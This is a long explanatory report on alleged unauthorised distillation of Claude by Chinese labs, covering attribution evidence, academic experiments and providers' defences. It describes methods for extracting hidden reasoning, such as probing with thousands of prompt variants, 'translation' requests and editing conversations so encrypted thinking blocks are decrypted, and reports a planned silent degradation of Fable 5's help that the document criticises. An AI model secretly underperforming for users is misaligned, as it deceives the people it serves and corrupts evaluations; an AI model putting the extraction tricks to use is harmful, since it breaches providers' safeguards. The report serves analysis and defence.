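The content of the requests also helps distinguish distillation from ordinary use. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. A consultancy could send that prompt innocently, but it is much harder to find an innocent explanation for tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

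The next step is to connect the group of accounts to a company. In February Anthropic relied on IP addresses, infrastructure details and the metadata that accompanies requests. It says it traced metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product plans. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

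Anthropic does not say what the revealing metadata was. A coding agent's requests can help identify who is using it, because they often include the path of the working folder, which may contain the user's name or the name of an internal project. If 200 seemingly unrelated accounts all sent code from the same unreleased Qwen project, Alibaba would be the obvious suspect.

Counting a lab's exchanges is harder than identifying the lab. Anthropic found that some of the accounts carrying Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so it has to sort the requests within an account rather than assign the whole account to one lab. Some of the traffic may also have had nothing to do with distillation. For example, an Alibaba programmer who uses a transfer station to fix a payments page is breaking Anthropic's rules but isn't training Qwen.

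Alibaba's traffic is easier to distinguish from ordinary use because a programmer would have no reason to send its fixed prompt. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges in February are more ambiguous, because many of them could have been ordinary coding work. Anthropic gives no error rate for any of its totals. The named labs very probably used Claude on a large scale, but the exact counts are less certain.

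Anthropic also makes claims about how the labs used Claude's answers, for example that they went into Qwen 3.7. It cannot watch Alibaba's training runs directly. But it alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help build its systems for developing models and that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline, so it may have seen some of the labs' code. Such code would be good evidence of what a lab meant to do with the answers, but it would not show which answers the lab finally used.

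### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic has published no request logs from the labs' accounts. Elsewhere in the September report, it lists the domains and a network address used in a dating-app scam so that other companies can look for them, but it lists nothing comparable for the seven labs. It has reasons to withhold such details, since the logs contain customers' private data and publishing its methods would help distillers avoid them.

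The relaying of customers' requests is the easiest part to test. A researcher could send the same questions to Moonshot's API and to a downloaded copy of Kimi, then compare the answers with Claude's, much as the CISPA team fingerprinted resold models. But the test would work only while Moonshot was relaying requests, and only on the requests it chose to relay. To test DeepSeek, the researcher would also have to send the questions through a coding agent.

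The American agencies' September advisory offers some support, since it names five of the seven labs Anthropic named. But the agencies may have relied partly on Anthropic's evidence, in which case the advisory is not independent confirmation. 刘 (2026), in the strongly anti-American *三大美国情报机构围剿中国AI，外交部商务部接连回击*, complains that the advisory cites no independent source against which its claims could be checked. He reports that it refers to billions of tokens and millions of interactions across six companies and several American models. These figures are too imprecise to confirm Anthropic's count of 151 million for one company.

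Some Chinese critics object to the label more than to the facts. *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), argues that Anthropic uses "distillation attack" for three different wrongs: breaking a contract, opening accounts by fraud and forwarding users' data without telling them. The distinction is useful because a lab could train on Claude's answers in breach of Anthropic's terms without stealing a card or exposing a customer, and evidence for one wrong does not prove the others. The commentary also calls the founders of the accused labs politically foolish, and says that ByteDance avoided the trouble by forbidding distillation after its experience with TikTok. ByteDance is not on Anthropic's list.

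### Did Moonshot distil Fable 5?

The most disputed accusation came from the White House. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model". He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched quickly between access methods to avoid detection, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He presented no evidence that answers from Fable 5 had gone into Kimi K3, as Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*.

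Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically. He wrote that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

Xian's dates leave out the three days in June when Fable 5 was first on sale, before its return on 1 July. Moonshot could also have finished K3's long pretraining stage earlier and then added some of Fable's answers in a last round of fine-tuning, which takes far less time.

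His reply is therefore a strong argument against the view that K3 is essentially a copy of Fable, but a weak one against the narrower claim that Moonshot used some of Fable's answers. Still, the short period limits how much Moonshot could have collected, and Kratsios bears the burden of proof. In its September account of Moonshot, Anthropic mentions Opus but not Fable. According to 刘, the American advisory published two days earlier did repeat the Fable accusation.

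### The companies' replies

Xian's post, on his own X account, is the most specific answer from inside any of the accused labs. 林 reports that Moonshot declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about the September report, and that DeepSeek had not replied to a request sent outside office hours. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond either. Alibaba had also not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when Chen and Zhang asked about the June letter.

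CyberScoop could not immediately reach DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax for its February article *Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of trying to illicitly take Claude's capabilities*. The lack of comment is not an admission, and a company facing possible American sanctions has good legal reasons to say nothing. China's commerce ministry has responded more fully, calling the American agencies' accusations groundless and saying that some American companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

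Others have defended the labs by criticising Anthropic. Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" and that the whole industry uses distillation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat research, told Bloomberg that Anthropic also uses distillation to improve its own models. He objected to unauthorised distillation because it lets competitors shorten their research and perhaps charge less.

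Many American readers had little sympathy for Anthropic in February. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it has no bearing on whether Alibaba sent the 151 million requests, and none of the replies above denies that it did.

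## Experiments on what a model learns from another's outputs

University researchers have directly measured how much small models improve when trained on another model's answers, which Anthropic's counts of exchanges do not measure. Researchers have also tested ways for a provider to make its answers less useful to a distiller.

### Full probabilities and sampled text

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running it picks one at random in those proportions. In classic distillation, the student learns from the whole list of probabilities. Write $p_T(v)$ for the probability that the teacher gives to token $v$, and $p_S(v)$ for the student's. Training lowers the loss

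$$L_{\text{full}} = \sum_v p_T(v)\,\ln\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

which is zero when the two lists agree and grows as they diverge. The developer adds up this loss over every position in the text.

An API customer usually gets only the chosen tokens. Many providers used to return some of the probabilities as well but have restricted them because of the risk of extraction, as Libon and colleagues note. A distiller who has only the text trains the student to make the teacher's answers likely. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, write this loss as

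$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{|r_i|} \ln p_S\!\left(r_i^{(t)} \mid q_i, r_i^{(<t)}\right)$$

where $r_i$ is the teacher's answer to question $q_i$, $r_i^{(t)}$ is token number $t$ of that answer, and $r_i^{(<t)}$ stands for the tokens before it. This is the negative log-likelihood of the answers. A token to which the student gave a low probability adds a lot to it.

Suppose a worked solution has reached the words "To solve this, first", and only three next words are possible. The last two columns show how strongly one training step pushes each word's score up or down.

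| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push from full probabilities | Push if the text says "factor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| factor | 0.6 | 0.3 | up 0.3 | up 0.7 |
| expand | 0.3 | 0.3 | none | down 0.3 |
| guess | 0.1 | 0.4 | down 0.3 | down 0.4 |

The full loss is $0.6\ln 2 + 0.3\ln 1 + 0.1\ln 0.25 = 0.28$. The text loss for the single word "factor" is $-\ln 0.3 = 1.20$. Training on the full probabilities leaves the student's score for "expand" unchanged, because its probability already matches the teacher's. Training on the text alone lowers the scores for both "expand" and "guess", because the text doesn't show that the teacher would have written "expand" three times in ten and "guess" only once.

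This error averages out over many samples. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average push from sampled text equals the push from the full probabilities. For "factor", the average push is $0.6 \times 0.7 - 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.3$. But estimating the teacher's 0.6 to within about five percentage points would take about 100 samples at this one position, and most positions in a long answer come up only once. A distiller who works through an API therefore needs more data to learn the same thing.

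### Traces, summaries and bare answers

The text loss has one term for every token, so a long reasoning trace gives the student far more to learn from than a one-line answer. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) measured the difference using DeepSeek's R1, whose traces anyone can read. They put 10,000 public questions to R1 and trained two students, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion, on different parts of its output. They tested both on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and JEEBench, which has harder problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics.

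| Student trained on | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
| Answers only | 61.0% | 21.6% | 44.0% | 17.2% |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0% | 24.0% | 45.8% | 18.2% |
| Reconstructed traces | 71.8% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 24.2% |
| Full traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 23.8% |

Training on answers alone made Qwen worse. Training on full traces raised its JEEBench score by 15 points but its MATH500 score by only one, apparently because its developer had already optimised it for MATH500. Llama's score on a coding test fell from 13.1% to 9.8% after it was trained on R1's full traces.

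The reconstructed traces came from a third model, which the team had trained on the traces of a weak open model. This third model wrote plausible reasoning to fit R1's answers and summaries.

Zhang and colleagues then tried the same method on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which hides its traces. The 10,000 queries cost $173.28. Qwen scored 76.0% on MATH500 when trained on the reconstructed traces, against 68.4% when trained on answers only.

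That comparison overstates what Qwen learned from GPT-5.4 mini, because the model that reconstructed the traces had learned from R1. Training Qwen directly on traces from R1, which is free to download, gave 72.2% on MATH500 and 43.7% on JEEBench, the same JEEBench score as with the reconstructed traces. When the team trained the reconstruction model on the weak model's traces instead of R1's, Qwen scored 73.2% and 31.6%, only two or three points better than with no further training. With R1-based reconstruction, however, increasing the number of queries from 5,000 to 15,000 raised Qwen's MATH500 score from 67.0% to 80.8%.

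Training Qwen on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers lowered its JEEBench score to 1.6%. The summaries mostly describe what GPT-5.4 mini is about to calculate, so a model trained on them may learn to describe a solution instead of working one out.

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that, for part of 2026, outsiders could recover hidden reasoning traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, so a distiller did not have to rely on summaries. The lengths of the recovered traces closely matched the reasoning token counts that the providers had reported. The team disclosed the flaw to the companies before publishing, and afterwards could no longer carry out the attacks.

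They compared the traces with other models' writing but did not train a student model on the traces. In one experiment, they began Kimi K3's reasoning with the first 1% of a trace from Claude Opus 4.8 and let Kimi write the rest, including the whole visible answer. On 15 science and mathematics questions, the share of words and short phrases from Claude's answer that also appeared in Kimi's rose from 16% to 31%. For Inkling, another open-weight model, the share barely changed (21% to 22%). Starting Kimi with Inkling's reasoning had no clear effect either.

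One would expect this if Kimi had trained on Claude's traces, but Panfilov and colleagues say it cannot establish distillation. They used few questions and could not check the recovered traces word for word. Kimi could also have learned Claude's style from public collections of Claude's reasoning.

### Why reinforcement learning adds to distillation

After training on a teacher's answers, a lab would normally go on to reinforcement learning. Distillation helps here because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before reinforcement learning can reinforce that success.

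Suppose a student model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and gets eight attempts in each round of reinforcement learning. The chance of at least one success in a round is 0.8%, so the model learns nothing from that problem in almost every round. If distillation raises its success rate to only 5%, that chance rises to 34%, and about a third of rounds include a correct attempt the model can learn from.

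The form of the distillation loss partly explains this. If the teacher gives "expand" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.001, that word alone adds $0.3\ln 300 = 1.7$ to the full loss. Distillation therefore spreads the student's probability over everything the teacher might write, including methods the student would rarely have tried. It also leaves some probability on mistakes, and reinforcement learning then reduces that probability.

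Javaheri and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on the same questions. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests. The smallest student had a teacher with 1.5 billion weights, and the others had a Qwen model with 14 billion weights as their teacher.

| Student | Before training | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
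| Llama, 3 billion weights | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |

The combination came first every time, but it beat reinforcement learning alone by six or seven points for Llama and Gemma and by about one point or less for the Qwen models. The team suspects that Qwen models are a poor test, because other research has found that they improve even with spurious rewards.

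Reinforcement learning also made up for missing traces. The team had a small model expand summaries into full solutions and trained the Llama student on those. On the two harder tests, this student averaged 10% after distillation, against 13% for one trained on full traces. After reinforcement learning, both scored about 22%, while a student trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 16%. But on the easier test, the student trained on expanded summaries finished 12 points behind the one trained on full traces. A second round of training closed that gap but left it about two points behind on the harder tests, so summaries were nearly as good as full traces.

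The team repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 as teachers. They had recovered full traces for two of the three, and for those two, training on expanded summaries again gave results similar to training on full traces. The Llama student averaged 29.1% after training on Claude's full traces, compared with 30.5% with the 14-billion-weight Qwen teacher. Claude is far stronger than that Qwen model, so the student's small size, or the questions, probably limited how much it could learn.

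### From small students to a frontier lab

That result is a reason not to apply any of these scores to a company like Moonshot. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 350 times as many weights as the largest student in the tables above. Javaheri and colleagues lacked the computing power to run their own reinforcement learning on models with more than 3 billion weights. None of the studies reproduces a frontier lab's training, which includes private data, much longer reinforcement learning and tests of which data to keep.

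A large student might get more from Claude because it can learn methods that a small one cannot follow, but it also starts much closer to Claude's level and has less to gain. Most of the experiments use mathematics problems with a single right answer, whereas the labs that Anthropic accuses mainly wanted coding and long agentic tasks.

There is better evidence that the order of training works at full scale. Javaheri and colleagues point out that, by its own account, DeepSeek developed R1 through three cycles of distillation followed by reinforcement learning, using its improved model each time to generate better training data. A lab could use another company's answers in the same process. DeepSeek's account shows that distilled data is useful in this process, but not how much better Claude's answers would be than those from the lab's own model.

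### Testing a defence fairly

Providers want to sell answers that are useful to customers but not for training a student model. "Antidistillation Sampling" proposes shifting the teacher's word choices towards those likely to harm a student trained on them. It reports that a student lost about 40% of its accuracy when the teacher lost 20% of its own.

Libon and colleagues argue that such a figure means little unless the tester states how many requests the distiller can make, how many different questions it has, and what the API lets it send and see. In the usual test, the distiller makes one request per question and trains the student on whatever comes back.

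A test of the defence should let the distiller repeat a question, as a real distiller could. The distiller should get at least as many tries as an honest customer needs to get a right answer. If the defence leaves the teacher right 70% of the time on every question, that is about 1.4 tries per question on average. The distiller can also delete repetitive passages before training, which requires no extra requests.

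The team tested antidistillation sampling this way on 5,231 school mathematics problems. Deleting the repetitions alone restored much of the student's lost accuracy. When the distiller made twice as many requests as there were questions, the student recovered almost completely under the three mildest settings of the defence. Letting the distiller choose the first word of each answer added about five more points. Anthropic no longer offers that option on its recent models.

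Javaheri and colleagues want the test to also include reinforcement learning. A moderate level of antidistillation sampling cut a small Qwen student's score after distillation from 38.0% to 30.7%, but after reinforcement learning the two versions of the student scored 40.6% and 41.3%. The defence seemed to fail, but it had little to protect, because the same student reached 40.3% through reinforcement learning without distillation.

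The paper's test on Llama, where distillation helps more, gave a different result. After reinforcement learning, the student scored 27.9% with clean data and 22.3% with lightly altered data, below the 24.3% it reached without any distillation. So the defence worked in that case, though it reduced the teacher's accuracy by a tenth. The phrase "easily break" in the paper's title is too strong for this defence.

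Ma and colleagues avoid harming the teacher's performance by having a second model rewrite each trace before the customer sees it. The rewritten trace must keep the right answer and still read well. They tried many instructions for the rewriting model, trained trial students on the results and kept the instructions that lowered the students' accuracy most. In the best case this cut a student's accuracy by 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. Stronger students lost more accuracy, apparently because they learned the bad reasoning more thoroughly.

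The same method can plant a watermark, an arbitrary association that a student model learns in training and that the provider can later test for by asking the student questions. This could help prove that distillation took place, with almost no false alarms. But the team assumed that the distiller makes one request per question and trains on the traces as delivered. A distiller that discards the supplied trace and reconstructs its own from the answer, as Zhang and colleagues did, would avoid the damage. It is unknown whether the watermark would survive this.

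*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense against distillers who use many accounts that doesn't reduce the quality of any answer. The system controls the random numbers used to choose the model's words. Each account gets fresh random numbers for every question, but the fifth algebra question from one account uses the same random numbers as the fifth algebra question from another. As a result, similar questions from different accounts tend to produce similar answers.

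In the simplest version of the theory, which ignores differences between questions, the student's error would normally shrink as $1/\sqrt{KT}$ when $K$ accounts make $T$ requests each. Under the defence, it would shrink only as $1/\sqrt{T}$. If 50 accounts made 20,000 requests each, the million answers would teach the student no more than 20,000 answers would.

The measured effect was much smaller. The team used a Qwen model with 397 billion weights as the teacher and asked it ten versions of each question. A Llama student improved from 43.6% to 73.4% on school mathematics when trained on ordinary answers, and to 62.7% when trained on answers given with the defence in place. Across five pairings of student and test, students kept between 56% and 81% of their normal improvement. Asking ten versions of each question also favoured the defence, which would work less well against a distiller that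 asks varied questions or sends all its similar questions through the same account.

Javaheri and colleagues expect defences that analyse many requests together to work better than those that alter individual answers. A mathematician and a distiller may ask for the same proof, and removing steps makes it less useful to both. Anthropic has added both kinds of defence.

### Whether safeguards survive distillation

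American providers also call unauthorised distillation a security risk, arguing that the student model may lack the teacher's safeguards. The argument is plausible up to a point. A distiller that wants code and mathematics collects few refusals and has good reason to delete those it gets. The separate filters that screen requests to Claude stay on the provider's servers. The student could therefore gain Claude's skill without its safeguards.

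Experiments partly support this. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), researchers trained teachers to refuse whenever a hidden trigger appeared. Students that learned from the teachers' text picked up little of this habit, while those that learned from the full probabilities could pick up much more. A refusal that appears only in rare circumstances is easy to miss in sampled text, like "expand" in the three-word example.

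Students pick up broader tendencies more easily, including bad ones. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes a teacher model that was instructed to be evil and produced training data on unrelated subjects. As the amount of data grew, the student's rate of unsafe answers rose from 2.0% to 33.7%, yet it began its replies to harmful requests with a refusal about as often as before. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student agents picked up unsafe habits even though the researchers had filtered the data. In one setting, unsafe behaviour rose by 34 percentage points. These effects may be weaker when one company trains on the outputs of another's model. In the first experiments on such hidden transfer, in 2025, it largely disappeared when teacher and student had different starting weights,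 as Claude and Qwen do.

Distillation can also transfer safety behaviour when a developer wants it to. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused almost everything to train students that learned its safety behaviour without refusing harmless requests. The loss of safeguards therefore results from what the lab collects and how it trains afterwards, and Chinese labs do train their models to refuse some requests.

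*K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on an open-source model of that name, reports the share of 194 malicious requests to an agent that each of four models fully refused. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused 71.6%, Kimi K3 69.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.8%. K2-Horizon, which Anthropic's accusations do not cover, refused 58.2%. All four did much worse when the malicious instructions were hidden in material the agent had to read.

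A test in Chinese gave a different result for Moonshot. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), 28.4% of Kimi K2.5's answers were unsafe, compared with 23.6% of DeepSeek-V3.2's, although Kimi refused far more often. MiniMax-M2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 gave substantially fewer unsafe answers than either. In its February accusation, Anthropic attributed about 90 times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to DeepSeek, so the results do not fit a simple rule that more distillation means fewer safeguards. With only four models, however, differences in the labs' own safety training could easily hide an effect of distillation.

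Neither test includes Claude, GPT, or a version of Kimi trained without the suspected data, so neither can show that distillation removed anything. Refusals are weak protection in an open-weight model anyway, since anyone can train them away.

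## How Anthropic changed Claude to make copying harder

Anthropic tries to recognise distillers by their requests, and it has also changed Claude so that distillers get less from each answer. In February 2026 it had detection systems but was still developing the changes to Claude.

### Recognising a distiller

By February, Anthropic had built several classifiers, programs that read requests and estimate how likely they are to belong to a distillation campaign. One sign is a prompt that gets Claude to write out a chain of thought, because a lab can train on that text. Anthropic also compares how accounts behave to find groups run by a single operator, a method it calls behavioural fingerprinting.

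Suppose one ordinary customer in 1,000 asks Claude on a given day to solve a statistics problem and explain every step. A filter that blocked all such requests would mostly affect students and analysts. Now suppose 300 accounts share payment details. If they belonged to ordinary customers, fewer than one of them, on average, would send such a request that day. If 200 of them send nearly the same prompt, one operator is almost certainly behind them, even though each prompt looks innocent on its own.

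Banning accounts one at a time achieves little when a reseller can replace them within hours. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against all of them together. But when it banned one pool of accounts that Alibaba was allegedly using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

Labs also test the filters. Anthropic describes one lab that sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Claude's defences stopped the vast majority, but a few worked, and the lab used those in a larger campaign. Another lab asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages.

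### The silent limits in Fable 5

Anthropic's most controversial measure came with the release of Fable 5 on 9 June. In the system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic announced that Fable would give weaker help with some AI development work without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage, which gives as examples building pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design.

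The hidden limits applied to requests for help with building large language models, not to attempts to copy Claude, although some reports described them as a defence against distillation. The system card contrasts the hidden limits on "frontier LLM development" with Anthropic's interventions in distillation attempts, cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, which users could see. Anthropic said it added the hidden limits because recent models can speed up their own development and because its terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models.

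The system card lists three possible methods: changing the user's prompt, adding numbers to the model's internal calculations to steer its behaviour (a steering vector), or switching on a small set of extra weights trained for the purpose. In each case, Fable would still answer, and the user would have no sign that it could have given a better answer.

Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% or more of their requests would be affected. AI developers probably send much more than average, so the share would be smaller, but a few customers would still have noticed a large effect if they had known to look for it.

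Researchers objected strongly. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that conflicts with Anthropic's goals. The policy would also have made evaluations unreliable. A university team testing Fable on chip design might have recorded a poor score and reported it as the limit of Fable's ability.

By 11 June Anthropic had apologised. It said hidden safeguards were easier to target narrowly and quicker to release, but that it had made the wrong trade-off. Affected requests would now go to Claude Opus 4.8, and users would be able to see the switch.

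Hiding the limit makes it harder to evade, because a lab can learn from a visible block which requests to reword, as the 12,000-request test shows. But secrecy deceives every honest customer the filter flags by mistake. It also lends some plausibility to the fear that a provider might sabotage a rival's code, although Anthropic announced only that Claude would give weaker help, not that it would plant flaws.

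### Tying the reasoning to its conversation

Anthropic's next big change was aimed squarely at distillation. It came with Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September.

Claude doesn't remember an API conversation between requests, so the customer's software resends the whole conversation each time. This includes Claude's earlier reasoning, which the API supplies as encrypted "thinking blocks" that the customer can send back but cannot read. Anthropic's servers decrypt the blocks so that Claude can continue its reasoning.

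Distillers found a way around the encryption. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could change the part of the conversation before a thinking block and get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. The replay attacks that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot and DeepSeek worked similarly, by moving saved reasoning into a new session.

The API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error. A developer can instead have the API remove the affected blocks, but Claude then answers without seeing its earlier reasoning.

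The check doesn't stop a distiller from leaving the conversation intact and adding a new message at the end, such as a request to translate the earlier reasoning. Anthropic still needs its classifiers to catch such requests.

Two other restrictions support the check. Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* explains that a model can read only some other models' blocks. For instance, Opus 5.5 cannot read blocks from Fable 5.1. This makes it harder to extract a stronger model's reasoning through a weaker one with fewer safeguards. On several models, including Fable 5.2, a block can be used only by the account that created it or a linked account, so a lab that loses an account can no longer take its saved blocks to a new one. This should also make conversation logs bought from resellers less useful, though the buyer can still train on the visible answers.

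Anthropic first applied the check to accounts created on or after 31 August, because it saw the most distillation among new accounts. It extended the check to all users for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. Users with older accounts can still edit conversations with Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, so an old account is probably worth more to a distiller than a new one.

Honest developers edit conversations too. A coding agent may replace old messages with a summary when the conversation gets too long, or add or remove tools partway through a job. Developers have to rewrite software that does this or use new features that Anthropic provides for the same purposes. Users of Claude Code don't have to change anything.

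Removing the thinking blocks also costs money, because Claude may have to redo its reasoning. If it writes 10,000 extra tokens, the customer pays 50 cents at Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million output tokens. This becomes expensive for an agent that edits its conversation thousands of times a day. Claude also loses reasoning when developers delete a password or personal data from a conversation, because Anthropic tells them to delete all the thinking blocks that come after it.

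### The results Anthropic reported in October

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic also said distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). These figures describe the same reduction, since 10 times fewer is a 90% cut and 100 times fewer is a 99% cut.

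Across this range, a distiller that used to collect a billion reasoning tokens a month would still get between 10 million and 100 million.

Some outside evidence supports the claim. The researchers who recovered hidden traces from Claude and other models in 2026 could no longer do so after they told the companies about the flaw. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so if a lab finds a method that the classifiers miss, its traffic drops out of the count and the defences appear to have improved.

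The figures also exclude logs bought from resellers, such as those SenseTime allegedly used, because the buyer sends no requests to Anthropic. A lab can also switch to another company's model, or train on Claude's visible answers and have a different model reconstruct the reasoning.

Even a 99% cut in exchanges may leave enough to be useful. It would reduce the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba to about 1.5 million, which is still 150 times the 10,000 questions used in one of the university experiments on small models. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs had collected. Distillation therefore still has some value, though the defences probably make it slower and more expensive.

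According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, Anthropic also reported that the system blocked fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. The number of bans is less impressive given that a single resale network once ran more than 20,000 accounts.

With an error rate of 0.1%, the system could block up to 100,000 harmless requests a day if customers made 100 million of them. If the errors were independent, a coding agent that sends 40 requests to finish a job would have about a 4% chance of having at least one wrongly blocked. The errors probably cluster, so most customers would never have a request wrongly blocked, but someone who studies how models reason might have it happen often.

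The share of blocked requests that come from honest customers also depends on how much distillation remains. The table assumes 100 million harmless requests a day, a false-alarm rate of exactly 0.1%, and a filter that catches 90% of distillers' requests. The first row uses Alibaba's alleged average for May to July.

| Distillers' requests per day | Correctly blocked | Wrongly blocked | Share of blocks that are wrong |
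|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million | 1.44 million | 100,000 | 6% |
| 160,000 | 144,000 | 100,000 | 41% |
| 16,000 | 14,400 | 100,000 | 87% |

If the defences make distillers mostly give up, most of the requests still blocked will come from honest customers. Anthropic could then loosen the filter, but the distillers might return.

### OpenAI, Google and shared intelligence

OpenAI has faced similar attacks. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September, describes an operation that the company first observed in early July. The operators manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing their protected reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption.

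In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* set out measures covering model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. If new methods also had a 0.2% success rate, a lab that tried 12,000 of them would still find about 24 that worked.

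When a conversation has been edited, OpenAI's API automatically drops the reasoning after the edit, while Anthropic's returns an error unless the developer chooses otherwise. OpenAI also checks what its models send to outside tools. Without this check, a distiller could ask a coding agent to save its private reasoning to a file, which the distiller could then read.

O'Shei reports that when OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, those given exact reasoning traces did better than those given summaries, even after some reinforcement learning. The university experiments found little difference on hard mathematics after reinforcement learning. Hiding traces may therefore protect some skills better than others.

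Google also hides Gemini's full reasoning. According to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*, Google reported a rise in distillation attacks on its models in the last quarter of 2025 and is working with OpenAI and Anthropic to counter them. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes all three companies, treats the extraction of reasoning traces as one of the most urgent problems.

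Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities. This can reveal campaigns that no single provider sees in full. In Zhipu's alleged hacking campaign, for example, Anthropic would see only Claude grading answers, while another American company would see its own model writing them. But if one company wrongly suspects an honest customer, sharing could lead that customer to lose access to several companies' models.

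### What customers and researchers lose

O'Shei argues that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them. An agent's reasoning is often the first sign that it has misunderstood its instructions, and a customer who sees this early can stop the agent before it deletes a database. A summary may mention the plan but leave out the sentence that would have worried the customer. The provider can read the full reasoning but knows less about what the customer wanted.

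This seems to be the most serious drawback of the new defences, because it affects every customer who runs agents, not just the few whom a filter blocks. Providers could reduce it by showing full traces to customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. But Anthropic found that distillers often opened false accounts through its routes for education, security research and start-ups. It now checks those applicants more strictly, which puts more of the burden on the students and independent researchers who most need access.

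Tying thinking blocks to accounts also makes experiments harder to repeat. Suppose a researcher publishes a long conversation with Fable 5.2 and a colleague tries to continue it from another account. The API removes Claude's earlier reasoning without returning an error, so the colleague is testing Claude under different conditions. A careful researcher can detect this because the API's response lists the removed blocks, whereas researchers had no way to detect the hidden limits Anthropic announced in June.

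## How much distillation explains Chinese progress

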